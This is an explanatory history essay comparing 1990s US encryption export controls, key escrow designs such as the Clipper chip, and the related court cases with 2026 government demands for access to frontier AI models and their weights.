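# State demands for exceptional access, from 1990s encryption to frontier AI models

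## What governments ask for, and the technology they ask it of

Exceptional access lets the state get past a technology's normal protections or limits when ordinary users and outsiders cannot. Governments have sought it mainly for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. In the 1990s the main case was encryption, which scrambles data so that outsiders cannot read it. The US government wanted spare keys to encrypted telephones and tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. In 2026 it made comparable claims over frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In both cases, officials argue that crime or national security gives the state a claim on privately built technology that no other customer has.

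### Encryption and keys

An encryption program combines a readable message, the plaintext, with a key, which is in effect a long number. The result is ciphertext, which reveals little or nothing about the original. In symmetric encryption, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the message. *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, a 2018 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compares this to a locked box that can't be forced open. Someone attacking a good cipher has to try one key after another until one fits.

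How long that takes depends on the length of the key in bits (binary digits). A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would get through all 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes and all 56-bit keys in a little over two years. For 128 bits it would need roughly 10^22 years. Key length therefore matters to governments. US rules once set a maximum key length for exports, and many companies sold weaker versions of their products abroad, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the 1990s disputes.

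Symmetric encryption requires two people to agree on a secret key before they can communicate secretly, which is difficult for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key and a linked private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Everyday systems often use this method only to deliver a symmetric key, which then encrypts most of the data.

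The National Academies' study called encryption "unbreakable" if the algorithm is suitable, the engineering sound and the key long enough. For the ciphers in everyday use, "unbreakable" has only ever meant that nobody knows a shortcut for breaking them. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat, and the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers are unaffected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that the labs have not cracked encryption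 but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

For the police, who holds an encryption key usually matters more than how long it is. If a telephone company or email provider can read what it carries, a court order to the provider is enough. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the sender's and receiver's devices can decrypt the messages. *Talking in the Dark*, a paper on rules for debating lawful access, describes device encryption in the same way, as a system to which not even the company that built it holds a key. An order to hand over the plaintext then achieves nothing unless the company changes its product. Investigators do have other options. The 2018 National Academies study cites six identified by the lawyer Orin Kerr and the security specialist Bruce Schneier, including guessing the passcode, exploiting a software flaw and finding another copy of the data.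 Most of the six require nothing from the manufacturer.

### Models, weights and the maker's limits

A frontier AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training the model on vast amounts of data. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model or retrain it. If the company publishes the weights (an open-weight model), it cannot take them back. If it keeps them under its control (a closed model), it can sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests over the internet and get answers. The host can watch for misuse, refuse customers or shut off the service.

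Companies limit what customers do with a hosted model through technical safeguards and usage policies. They train the model to refuse certain requests and use separate filters to block others. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past these safeguards. A usage policy is a set of contract terms restricting what the customer may do. A model may refuse work that the contract permits or do work that the contract forbids, so a government that wants a model without limits may need both a new contract and a differently trained model.

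The maker of an end-to-end encrypted messaging service usually cannot obey an order to produce messages without rebuilding the service. An AI company, by contrast, could drop a clause from a contract immediately, so the argument is about whether it is entitled to refuse. Once a model's weights are public, the company's consent hardly matters, and a government's request for an early look comes too late. In August 2026 the White House nonetheless told developers that its voluntary testing program would exclude open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

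### The narrow sense and the wide one

The term "exceptional access" comes from a 1996 National Academies study of cryptography policy. Its chapter *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information* uses the term for situations in which an authorized party needs the plaintext of encrypted data and can get it. "Exceptional" here means the opposite of "routine." The state is one of three such parties in the chapter, along with an employer who needs an absent employee's files and a user who has lost a key. The employer and the user both have reasons to cooperate with a backup scheme.

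*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), an analysis by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, kept the 1996 wording but dealt only with governments. A Lawfare analysis of a British order to Apple uses "exceptional access" more narrowly still, as another name for key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of users' keys. British officials tend to say "lawful access," which emphasizes the warrant rather than the engineering (for example, in the UK Government's *Senate Judiciary Committee lawful access UK testimony*).

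None of these definitions fits an AI model, which has no plaintext to recover. In the wide sense, exceptional access still means that a state gets past a limit binding everyone else, but the limit need not be a cipher. This could make the term too broad, since governments often negotiate special terms with suppliers, and a discount on software is not exceptional access. The wide sense is useful only where the state gets past a protection or restriction that the maker keeps in place for other people.

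### Six kinds of demand

The most familiar demand is for the means to decrypt. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key.

A state without a key can instead compel technical help. In February 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to create a way into encrypted iCloud data worldwide. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Groundhogs Day All Over Again* called this demand for blanket access unprecedented, because earlier demands had been for help in specific cases. Apple is not allowed to comment on the order, so the public knows its terms only from press reports.

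Governments also restrict other people's access to technology. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, recounts that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and that the company ended up cutting off every customer.

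Ten days earlier President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order on inspecting models before release. It invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. A classified test determines which models qualify. That August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, described a broader goal, saying "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

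The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude without the company's limits, and demanded it for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic held out for restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Of the kinds of access governments seek, possession of a copy of the model has been the least contested so far. Section 6603 of the US defense act for 2026 calls for testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies host in classified environments, which presupposes that the agencies have the models (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). Having a copy is attractive because access can otherwise be cut off. In June 2026 parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the agency's own government imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

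Of these, the means to decrypt and compelled help with decryption are access in the strict, 1996 sense. Use without the maker's limits and a copy of closed weights are access only in the wide sense. A copy of weights that anyone can download is not exceptional. Denial gives the state nothing new to read or run, and changes only what other people have. But a state can use it to bargain for access. In the 1990s, Kehl and colleagues write, the US government offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they agreed to retain the keys.

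Inspection before release is hard to classify. On paper it is a form of access, and the June order says that it authorizes no mandatory licensing. But the order also has the government help choose which outsiders get a model early, and VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models," which he does not name. If he is right, inspection already works in part as control over everyone else's access.

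### Timeline, 1991 to December 2026

The starting point for this history is a little arbitrary. Abelson and colleagues trace the "Crypto Wars" to quarrels in the 1970s over computer exports and academic publishing. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, in a talk to the National Academies, dated "Crypto War I" from 1992 to 2000. Kehl and colleagues cover most of the events from 1993 to 2014.

- June 1991: The programmer Phil Zimmermann releases PGP, a free program that gives ordinary people strong encryption.
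- 1992: An FBI unit warns that within three years at most 40% of criminal wiretaps will be intelligible.
- 1993: The White House proposes the Clipper chip.
- May 1994: Blaze finds a flaw in the Clipper system.
- October 1994: Congress passes a law that makes telephone carriers provide an interface for police wiretaps.
- 1996: An executive order moves most commercial encryption off the US list of munitions.
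- September 1999: The White House announces the end of nearly all export limits on retail encryption products.
- 2000: The push for key escrow ends, by the account of Abelson and colleagues.
- June 2013: Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance begin.
- September 2014: Apple and then Google announce encryption by default on phones.
- February 2016: The FBI seeks to compel Apple to help unlock a dead attacker's phone in the San Bernardino case.
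- November 2016: Britain enacts the Investigatory Powers Act.
- November 2018: Two technical directors from British intelligence publish six principles for exceptional access.
- August 2021: Apple announces client-side scanning (checking content on the user's own device), a plan it later abandons.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an order on AI, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
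- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with a US government institute, as PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* recounts.
- February 2025: The press reveals the secret British order to Apple.
- January 9, 2026: The Pentagon's chief orders an "AI-first" military, in a memorandum that Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, criticizes.
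- Early 2026: Contract talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic break down, and the Pentagon designates the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude it.
- April 2026: Axios reports that the NSA is using Anthropic's Mythos model anyway.
- May 2026: More AI companies sign federal testing agreements.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs the order on access before release.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Secretary's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 goes to Anthropic.
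- August 2026: The White House completes its testing framework but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- December 2, 2026: The NSA and eight technology companies urge an immediate encryption upgrade, as reported by Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Tech giants issue urgent AI encryption warning*.
- December 5, 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic publish their joint statement on weaknesses in encryption.

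### What each kind of evidence can show

Statutes, orders and court files are the best evidence of what a government asked for and on what authority. They are weaker evidence of what happens afterwards, as the difference between the June order's text and VandeHei's reporting suggests, and some important ones are secret.

Engineering analysis can show that a design has a weakness or needs something dangerous in order to work. An escrow system, for example, needs highly sensitive keys that are always available. Analysis cannot establish how often attackers will succeed or what an investigation loses without access. It also requires a design to analyze, and Abelson and colleagues complained that law enforcement had never stated its requirements completely enough. Failures of real systems provide some of the missing evidence. Chinese agents got into Google's database of surveillance targets,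 which shows that the danger is real. But the failure rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many comparable systems have stayed safe or how many break-ins went unnoticed.

The National Academies found in 2018 that the data were incomplete on both how encryption affects investigations and how much criminals deliberately use it, so statistics could not settle how much the police need access. Forecasts deserve particular suspicion, because the FBI's 1992 warning did not come true. Abelson and colleagues judged in 2015 that police surveillance had become much more effective since then.

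Case reports are vivid, but usually one side picks them. The 1996 National Academies chapter prints an FBI list of cases that includes a Chicago gang's plot to shoot down an airliner, which wiretaps helped to prevent. According to a footnote in the same chapter, none of the criminal wiretap orders in 1988 were for arson, explosives or weapons cases, and most concerned drugs and gambling. The plot is evidence that a wiretap can matter enormously, but the 1988 figures give a better idea of how wiretaps are typically used.

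Abelson and colleagues attribute the relaxation of US export controls to industry pressure, looser European rules, court decisions and growing reliance on online commerce. These happened only once and close together, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgment.

The record on AI models is newer, and much of it is not public. The benchmark that determines which models the government inspects is classified. The testing framework was still unpublished on October 13, 2026, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. Until such documents are released, much of what anyone can say about inspection in practice depends on reporters and the officials who talk to them.

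## The legal record of encryption export controls, 1991 to 2000

The export controls of the 1990s left a much fuller public record than federal testing of AI models has so far. Agencies printed their rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and three lawsuits forced officials to defend those rules in court. The government loosened the restrictions in steps between 1996 and 2000. Courts came close several times to a final ruling on whether the controls were constitutional, but the government changed the rules first.

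### Encryption as a munition

In 1991 US export law classed most encryption as a munition, as it did tanks. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president designate "defense articles," which make up the U.S. Munitions List, and exporters need a license for anything on it. One entry covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information," as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The list's body-armor entry covered only armor made or adapted for military use, but the encryption entry had no such limit, so it covered private email programs as well as military software.

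The State Department ran the list, and anyone unsure whether it covered a product could ask the department for a ruling. Congress had barred the courts from reviewing these designations. The NSA advised on whether a product belonged on the list and how its export would affect national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a January 2001 history of the rules.

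It was possible to "export" encryption without sending anything abroad. Disclosing the software or technical data to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counted, so a talk at an American conference might need a license. (The June 2026 directive to Anthropic had a similar reach.)

In practice, the State Department generally allowed the export of commercial products with 40-bit keys. It also allowed some software using DES, the government's 56-bit standard cipher, to go to financial institutions and US-controlled subsidiaries. No statute restricted domestic use of encryption, but software companies complained that building one product for the domestic market and a weaker one for export was impractical.

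The broad meaning of "export" put Phil Zimmermann in legal danger. After he released PGP in 1991, copies spread over the internet, and federal investigators examined whether he had broken the arms-export rules. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cited his statement that he had been the target of a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software online. Prosecutors dropped the matter in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided in his case whether posting a program on an American computer amounted to exporting it. At the end of that year, the Commerce Department issued a regulation that treated posting encryption software online as an export unless the publisher took adequate precautions to keep it from leaving the country.

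### The move from State to Commerce

That regulation was part of a larger change. On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered nonmilitary encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods. The U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) stated that the transfer "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items." Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

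Commerce normally exempted software that was already public, and it had procedures for easing controls on goods that foreigners could buy elsewhere. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by Commerce's export licensing agency, the Bureau of Export Administration, excluded encryption from both. The president had determined that exporting encryption could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts about those products could not go before the public or a court without revealing classified information. This removed the exporters' most practical argument, that the controls were pointless because foreigners could get equivalent products elsewhere.

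Exporters now needed a Commerce license for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applied. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, and the Justice Department gained a vote.

Printed books containing source code (a program as a programmer writes it) remained exempt, but the same code on a diskette was controlled. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) called the note setting out this distinction "intriguing if somewhat baffling." The bureau seems to have doubted that the distinction would last, because it reserved the option of controlling printed code that a scanner could read.

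### Longer keys in exchange for key recovery

The 40-bit limit marked roughly where easy approval stopped, though an exporter could always apply for a license to sell something stronger. Under the 1996 rule, mass-market software using either of two named ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits qualified for review in seven working days. The company phoned Commerce for a sample text and key, encrypted the text with its product and mailed back the result so officials could confirm that the product used the approved cipher.

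For stronger products the administration wanted something in return. It promoted "key recovery," a term that took in key escrow and similar ways of keeping a key where officials could get it. After a one-time review, a company could export key-recovery products with keys of any length. The conditions were demanding:

- The product could not encrypt anything until officials were able to recover the key "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user."
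- Whoever held the keys had to produce them within two hours of a lawful government request.
- Employees with access to the keys needed either a clean criminal record and a good credit check or a government security clearance.

From January 1997, a manufacturer that did not yet have a key recovery product could export 56-bit encryption products without it if its senior management submitted a plan to develop and market products with key recovery. Each permission lasted six months, and renewal depended on meeting the plan's milestones. The bureau said it allowed these exports "in exchange for specific commitments to key recovery products and services."

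In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine to attack DES that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying all 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values of a 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds. The extra 16 bits in a 56-bit key multiply the work by 2^16, or 65,536, so trying every value would take a little over nine days.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Treatment under US export rules |
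|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds | Generally exportable in the early 1990s |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.3 days | From 1997 with a key-recovery plan; from the end of 1998 without one |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.5 years | Mass-market products license-free from January 2000, after a review |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years | Exportable to most private users from January 2000, after a review |

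On average the right key turns up halfway through the search, so one such machine could break about 80 DES keys a year. That is enough to read the messages of a few chosen targets but not a whole country's traffic, although a government could build more machines. A 40-bit key gave almost no protection against anyone with this equipment, while no realistic number of machines could search a meaningful share of the possible 128-bit keys. Products with the shorter keys stayed in use for years, and attackers could later exploit the weak encryption that the export rules had left in them.

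The administration gave up the exchange before the two years were out. It had already agreed in May 1997 to approve products of any key length made specifically for financial transactions. In September 1998 it announced that companies could export 56-bit products after a one-time review, with no promise about key recovery. The bureau published the rule carrying this out on December 31, 1998, according to its *Correction to Encryption Items* (1999). The old offer was due to expire that day. The same round of changes allowed exports of stronger encryption to insurers, medical users and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, and to online merchants with some restrictions. That December, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to free mass-market products with keys up to 64 bits.

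### The January 2000 rule and the duties that survive

The White House announced a much larger change on September 16, 1999. Companies, privacy groups and internet advocates criticized the first draft of the regulations, and Commerce broadened them before publication. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on January 14, 2000. It allowed exports of encryption with any key length to individuals, companies and other nongovernment users everywhere except embargoed destinations, which included the seven countries the United States then listed as supporters of terrorism.

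Most new products still needed a technical review before sale, but the exporter could ship to nongovernment customers 30 days after filing a complete request, unless the bureau objected. A company that had already been through a review could lengthen its product's keys if it certified in a letter that it had changed nothing else. Exporters needed a license to sell to foreign governments, except for retail products.

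The rule treated source code most leniently. A programmer who published code without charging royalties for products built on it needed no review and only had to email the bureau the web address or a copy. The bureau added that posting code where anyone could download it would not by itself count as knowing that a prohibited person would get it. Under these terms, Zimmermann would have needed only to email the bureau to release PGP. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) accompanied the rule. According to a government summary of the announcement, foreign employees of US computer companies no longer needed an export license to work on encryption in the United States.

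The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the controls the government kept: review before sale, reports after export, and licensing of strong encryption for foreign governments, military organizations and "nations of concern." In October 2000, a second rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* dropped the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

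The Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor agency, later removed the license exception for key recovery as obsolete, along with the separate restrictions on giving foreigners technical help. Commercial encryption is still on the Commerce Control List, but the remaining rules mostly require paperwork for ordinary products and licenses for sensitive ones. Exporters must submit some products for classification before selling them, report certain products or sales, and get a license for some sales to foreign governments. Exports to embargoed countries remain prohibited. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard.

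### Karn and the diskette

The lawsuits took place during the same period as these changes. In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with a section of printed source code. The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a defense article. He lost two appeals within the department, the second in June 1995, and then sued. Karn argued that it was arbitrary to treat the diskette and the book differently, and that the restriction violated his First Amendment right to free speech.

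Judge Charles Richey ruled against him in March 1996. Richey held that a statute barred the courts from reviewing the designation of the diskette. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered source code. He found that the government was regulating the diskette because of what it could do, so he applied the test the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. That test allows a restriction not aimed at ideas if the government has the power to impose it, it serves an important interest, and it limits speech no more than necessary.

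Karn's best argument was that controlling his diskette achieved nothing, because the code was either already available abroad or so weak that the NSA could break it. Richey refused to consider this argument, which he saw as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy. He did distinguish the diskette from the book, because Karn had conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use. That is true, but a patient person could type it into a computer. *Karn* is therefore weak evidence that the controls worked, since Richey declined to examine the one argument that bore on whether they did.

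By the time an appeals court took up the case, the Commerce Department had replaced the State Department's rules with its own. In 1997 the court sent the case back to the district court, where the government defended the controls again under the new rules.

### Bernstein and the withdrawn opinion

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make fun of the export rules. The government restricted exports of encryption but not of one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. Bernstein showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption system. His source code ran to fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

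In 1992 Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his encryption code and a paper describing it. The department told him he would need a license for the code, for instructions in English and for the paper. It withdrew the claim over the paper only in June 1995, after he had sued. The district court ruled for him three times. It held first that source code was speech, then that the State Department's licensing system was unconstitutional, and in August 1997 that the Commerce Department's replacement system was also unconstitutional.

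On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were a "prior restraint," a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which US courts treat with great suspicion. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine, but Fletcher concluded that a little "direct functionality" did not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have.

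Once she treated the code as expression, the licensing system was hard to defend. Officials could refuse a license on grounds as vague as "foreign policy interests." They had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but a referred application had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not challenge the decision in court. The government did not argue that publication would cause the kind of direct and immediate danger that can justify a prior restraint.

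Judge Thomas Nelson argued in dissent that exporting encryption code is closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who receive it want a tool for keeping their messages secret and have no interest in reading it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as applied to his own academic work, but not seek to have them struck down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, who joined Fletcher, conceded that Nelson had a valid point about function. Nelson was probably right about most users, but the government had submitted nothing to rebut Bernstein's experts on how cryptographers use code, so the majority had a one-sided record.

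On September 30, 1999, less than five months after Bernstein's victory, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew its May opinion and granted a rehearing before a larger panel in a two-sentence order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*. A withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent, although people still cite this one as if it were. The government then issued the January 2000 rule, and in April the Ninth Circuit returned the case to the district court without rehearing it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the district court ruled in July 2003 "despite his new claims," which did not succeed.

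### Junger and the status of code

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. He worried that the rules might stop him from admitting foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, and he wanted to put his own encryption programs on his website. In July 1997 Commerce told him that its controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but an electronic copy would need a license if it contained controlled software. Junger never applied for one. He sued, and a district court held that encryption source code was too functional for the First Amendment to protect. Nelson later relied on that ruling in his *Bernstein* dissent.

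The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed the district court's ruling in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000). The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Under the ruling, courts consider the code's function when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the regulation would reduce them, which is more than Richey had required in *Karn*.

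The Sixth Circuit did not apply this test. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the record did not show whether it did here. Because Commerce had rewritten its rules after the oral argument, they sent the case back to the district court to decide whether Junger could still challenge the regulations as a whole.

Of the three cases, only *Junger* left a standing appellate ruling that source code is protected speech. It binds federal courts in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. The slogan "code is speech" overstates that protection, because the government can still restrict protected speech if it justifies the restriction, and a strong enough security case could do so. None of the three produced a final appellate decision on whether export licensing of encryption was an unconstitutional prior restraint, or on how much proof of harm the government needs.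 They also did not decide the status of object code, which Fletcher expressly left open because Snuffle did not involve any. Model weights resemble object code more than anything Bernstein or Junger wanted to publish, because people run them but can't read them as they read source code.

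## Engineering analyses of access designs, from Clipper to scanning on phones

Export controls limited who could buy strong encryption but did not give the police access to encrypted communications. For that, the government needed a product with access built in, and in April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip. The government built the chip, so outsiders could test real hardware, whereas most later proposals existed only on paper.

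### How Clipper worked

Clipper was a tamper-resistant chip. Only one full product ever used it, AT&T's TSD-3600, which plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base and cost more than $1,000. AT&T had announced the device in 1992 with the 56-bit DES cipher. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a memoir of his time as an AT&T researcher, Blaze (2011) recalls that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. Officials persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a significant quantity.

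*Key Escrowing Today*, a 1994 paper by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, described the system in detail. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed it for the government as an outside expert. Smid managed the escrow program at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a symmetric cipher that the NSA had designed. Skipjack's 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, so a machine that could try every DES key in nine days would need more than 400,000 years to try every Skipjack key at the same speed. The NSA classified the cipher so that nobody could build a compatible product without the access feature, and did not publish it until June 24, 1998, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. The government invited a few outside cryptographers, including Denning, to examine Skipjack in place of public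 scrutiny. They found no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor or of a successful attack by any known method.

Each chip contained a 32-bit device number, an 80-bit device key of its own and a "family key" that all the chips shared. Technicians programmed the chips in a secure facility while officers from two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury, watched. A computer there split each device key into two components using exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ:

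device key = component 1 XOR component 2

For example, if the device key were 1011 and the first component 0110, the second would be 1101. NIST kept one component and the Treasury kept the other, both encrypted on floppy disks in safes. Someone who stole only one component would learn nothing about the device key, because every possible key would still be equally likely.

When two callers pressed the button on their devices, the devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key for that call. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit block, the law enforcement access field:

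access field = E_family [ E_device (session key), device number, checksum ]

E stands for encryption with the key whose name follows it. The encrypted session key took up 80 bits, the device number 32 and the checksum 16. The receiving chip used the checksum to test whether the field was genuine, and would not decrypt the call unless it passed.

### One tapped call

Under the procedures in force in 1994, a wiretap on a Clipper telephone would have gone like this:

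1. A court authorizes the tap. Agents intercept the suspect's line and find that a call is encrypted.
2. They run it through a "decrypt processor," which uses the family key to open the outer layer of the access field and reads the device number.
3. They send the number to both escrow agents with a certification of their legal authority. A government attorney on the case confirms that the tap is authorized.
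4. Officers from the two escrow agents find the components for that chip and bring them to the investigators on disks.
5. The processor decrypts the components and combines them into the device key.
6. The device key decrypts the session key, and the session key decrypts the call. Both callers' devices use the same session key, so the agents can hear both sides.
7. By the end of the authorized period, an agent erases the device key and sends the escrow agents a confirmation.

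The government planned to automate most of this and to get from a valid request to decrypted speech within two hours. When Denning and Smid wrote, there was one prototype processor, and the escrow agents had not yet released any operational key.

Investigators needed the escrow agents only from the third step on. Anyone with the family key could identify the device making a call. Once released, the device key would also decrypt any recorded earlier call from that chip, whether or not the warrant covered it. Only the rules about using and erasing keys guarded against this.

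### Blaze's finding and Denning's defense

In 1994 Blaze found that Clipper's checksum was too short to guarantee that an access field was genuine. A caller could therefore use the NSA's strong cipher while sending the government a field from which it could recover nothing. The government had put the cipher in sealed, expensive hardware largely to prevent this. The flaw did not help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper's customers. Blaze found it using a sample data card from the NSA, which had agreed in advance that he could publish.

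Denning and Smid replied that the weakness was impractical to exploit during a live telephone call and that production versions of the card would have a countermeasure. They were less worried about criminals who avoided Clipper, since they could always use other encryption. This is a reasonable defense of the checksum, but in making it Denning and Smid conceded an objection critics had made from the start, that criminals had little reason to buy a product the government had announced it could decrypt.

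In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995), Frankel and Yung reported that the access field did not reliably identify the chip that produced it, so an innocent person's key might be released from escrow. They accepted that investigators needed a mechanism like escrow and thought a better design could have prevented the problem.

Denning had a stronger argument for Clipper than the reply to Blaze. Ordinary telephone calls in 1993 were not encrypted, so Clipper would have protected its customers against thieves, business rivals and foreign spies, with a cipher far stronger than DES. Abusing the access feature would have required both components of the key and a decrypt processor. Nobody who worked in the system had to see a key, auditors could check the records, and the standard was voluntary. In exchange, the police would keep a wiretapping power that courts already supervised.

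That is a good argument if the alternative is a telephone with no encryption. It is weaker if the alternative is the DES telephone that AT&T recalled to make room for Clipper. The DES telephone was easier for a well-funded attacker to break, but the government held no copy of its keys. Denning and Smid said they were describing the safeguards, not assessing how well they would work. The safeguards were at least plausible with one processor and two safes, but the next group of critics asked what would happen with thousands of products and millions of users.

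### The 1997 report on key recovery

Clipper failed politically, and by 1996 the administration was promoting key recovery, in which private companies could hold the keys. In May 1997, eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze, responded with *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They analyzed what any system would need to meet the requirements set for every proposal, rather than examining a particular product. Those requirements included secret access within two hours, at any time of day, to calls and messages as well as stored files.

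Such a system would need secret keys that were both well protected and constantly available, which are hard to combine. A bank can lock a rarely used key in a vault, but a recovery agent has to be able to use its keys at three in the morning. The agent would have to:

- identify the officer making the request, who might come from any of more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies;
- check the court order, its dates and the identity of the target;
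- retrieve the right key and send it securely;
- keep a record that auditors could trust.

An impostor who stole an officer's digital signature could use it to forge requests for other keys. Customers, who are usually the first defense against such fraud, would not notice anything wrong because the government required that they not know about the requests.

Abelson and colleagues also described the simplest possible design, in which every product encrypts its session keys with a single public key belonging to the recovery agent. This design is easy to build, and its security might be provable under the right assumptions. But anyone who steals the matching private key can read everything. Designers can reduce the danger by giving the agent many keys or splitting each one, but this adds complexity and at least doubles the agent's costs. They can trade one risk for another, but Abelson and colleagues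 saw no way to remove them all.

Another objection concerned officials' claim that businesses wanted key recovery for their own purposes. Businesses do want backups of the keys to stored files, but hardly anyone wants a backup of the key to a telephone call, because the two devices can agree on a new key if the first one fails. Key recovery for communications would therefore serve the government almost exclusively, while customers carried the risk and much of the cost.

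Defenders could point to safeguards like those Denning had described, and to companies that already kept spare keys for their employees. Abelson and colleagues answered that a supervisor who recovers a colleague's key usually knows the colleague. They thought a global system would inevitably sometimes release the wrong key or grant a fraudulent request. They did not estimate how often this would happen, and they gave no calculation for their cost figure of potentially many billions of dollars. They concluded only that the risks "may ultimately prove unacceptable," and they declined to condemn any particular bill or product.

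### Messages and phones in "Keys Under Doormats"

All eleven and four others signed *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015, after the FBI's director and the British prime minister had called for access to encrypted phones and messages. Neither had offered a design, so Abelson and colleagues supplied two likely ones.

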